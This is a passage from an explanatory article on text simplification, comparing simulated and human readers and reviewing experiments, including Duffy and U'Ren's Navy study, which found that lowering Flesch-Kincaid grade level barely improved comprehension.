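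Three non-native students judged 80 of the summaries and preferred the system to a rival 72 percent of the time. Three schoolchildren judged ten and preferred it 62 percent of the time. However, the children rated its biomedical summaries 2.83 out of 5 for simplicity, the same as the rival's. No one with an attention deficit took part, and nobody took a comprehension test. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated readers aren't based on data from real ones.

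Agrawal and Carpuat gave their comprehension questions to both people and UnifiedQA, a question-answering model. The model's scores ranked the nine simplification systems much as people's did, with a correlation of 0.84, but it couldn't distinguish systems that performed similarly. It also did better on the human-written simplifications than on the originals, which would suggest that simplifying improved comprehension, but people did about equally well on both.

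Simulated readers can therefore help find unexplained terms or missing facts in a draft, as RepQA's automatic test does, but they can't yet replace people in measuring comprehension. They would first have to miss the same questions as the readers they imitate, on texts their developers hadn't used to adjust them.

### Rewriting passages for Navy recruits

Researchers had tested whether lowering a text's grade helps readers long before language models could do the rewriting. Duffy and U'Ren (1982), in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, rewrote eight passages from a standard reading test for the US Navy. They replaced uncommon words with ones from lists of easy words, turned every sentence into a simple one, or did both:

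| Version | Words per sentence | FKGL |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.3 | 11.5 |
| Easier words | 22.0 | 10.1 |
| Simpler sentences | 9.8 | 7.3 |
| Both | 10.2 | 5.5 |

The people who rewrote the passages followed the usual advice on clear writing instead of just trying to lower the score, and they adjusted pronouns and connecting words to keep each passage flowing. If the formula measured a cause of difficulty, a drop of six grade levels should have helped readers understand the text, especially weaker readers.

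Simplifying the passages made little difference in three of the four tests. When 230 recruits saw the questions before reading, easier words raised the share of correct answers from 60.0 to 63.3 percent. When 571 recruits took a hurried test with the text in view, easier words raised the weakest readers' scores from 26.0 to 30.7 percent. In a fill-in-the-blank test like the one used to derive FKGL, 124 recruits scored 1.5 points higher on passages with both easier words and simpler sentences than on the originals. Simpler sentences alone produced no significant gain in any test.

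The exception was when 244 recruits had to answer from memory without having seen the questions. Easier words raised the weaker readers' scores by 13 percent, while stronger readers gained almost nothing. Easier words helped most, even though they lowered FKGL least. Adding simpler sentences lowered FKGL by another 4.6, but weaker readers scored lower than with easier words alone.

Duffy and U'Ren then checked whether their questions were sensitive enough to detect differences in difficulty. Among the eight original passages, readers answered more questions correctly on those with a lower FKGL, with correlations of −0.70 and −0.57 in the two tests they analysed. So FKGL could help predict which passages people would understand, but rewriting a passage to lower its FKGL barely changed how well they understood it.

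The experiments had some flaws. The versions with easier words also came with easier-worded questions, and in two of the tests random assignment left groups with somewhat different reading skills. The groups were also too small to rule out a gain of a few points. But these problems can't easily explain why a difference of six grades had so little effect.

The earlier experiments that Duffy and U'Ren review had similar results. Coleman (1962) compared versions of a psychology textbook that averaged 38.6 and 15.4 words per sentence and found only a marginal difference in comprehension. Siegel, Lautman and Burkett (1974) lowered the reading level of technical materials by 3.5 grades and found a marginal benefit in one of three experiments. The readability researcher George Klare argued that such studies fail to show a benefit when readers are highly motivated, know the subject or have plenty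 of time. Duffy and U'Ren tried to avoid these problems by choosing unfamiliar passages and unmotivated readers, and by hurrying the readers in one test, but still found little benefit.

Other kinds of rewriting have worked better. Britton and Gülgöz (1991), in *Using Kintsch's Computational Model to Improve Instructional Text*, found the places in a 1,000-word text where readers had to infer a missing link, and added those links. In an experiment with 170 undergraduates, recall of the revised text was much higher. Adding a link can raise FKGL, for example by joining two sentences with "because".

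Simplification also seems to help people who are learning the language. Agrawal and Carpuat cite a 1993 study in which 483 Japanese students understood English texts better when the texts were simplified or had explanations added. Navy recruits and native speakers recruited online may have had less to gain.

### Lower grades and comprehension of the same text

None of these studies shows that lowering a text's FKGL by itself improves comprehension. Duffy and U'Ren's recruits gained almost nothing from a six-grade drop. Agrawal and Carpuat's readers did no better with the human simplification, although its FKGL was about three grades lower.

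An eye-tracking study of simplified news found that text can become easier to read without being better understood. *The Effect of Text Simplification on Reading Fluency and Reading Comprehension* (Gruteke Klein, Shubi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 42 percent of native English speakers read the simplified versions more easily, but only 2 percent answered more questions correctly. Each person read 27 original and 27 simplified paragraphs, so the test could easily miss an individual's modest gain. Still, chance alone would produce about 2 percent under the usual threshold for significance.

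Google's trial offers the best evidence that simplifying a text can improve comprehension, and FKGL fell in its three printed examples. But those rewrites also defined terms and stated conclusions more directly, so the lower grade may have been a side effect. Guidroz and colleagues published all 31 texts with their simplified versions and questions, so another researcher could compare the change in FKGL for each text with the change in correct answers. With only 31 texts, the estimate would be rough.

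A new experiment could separate the effects of shorter sentences and explained terms by giving each reader one of four versions of the same text: the original, one with shorter sentences, one with explained terms, and one with both. If readers learned more from the explanations than from the shorter sentences, a reward based on FKGL would train models to make the less useful change.
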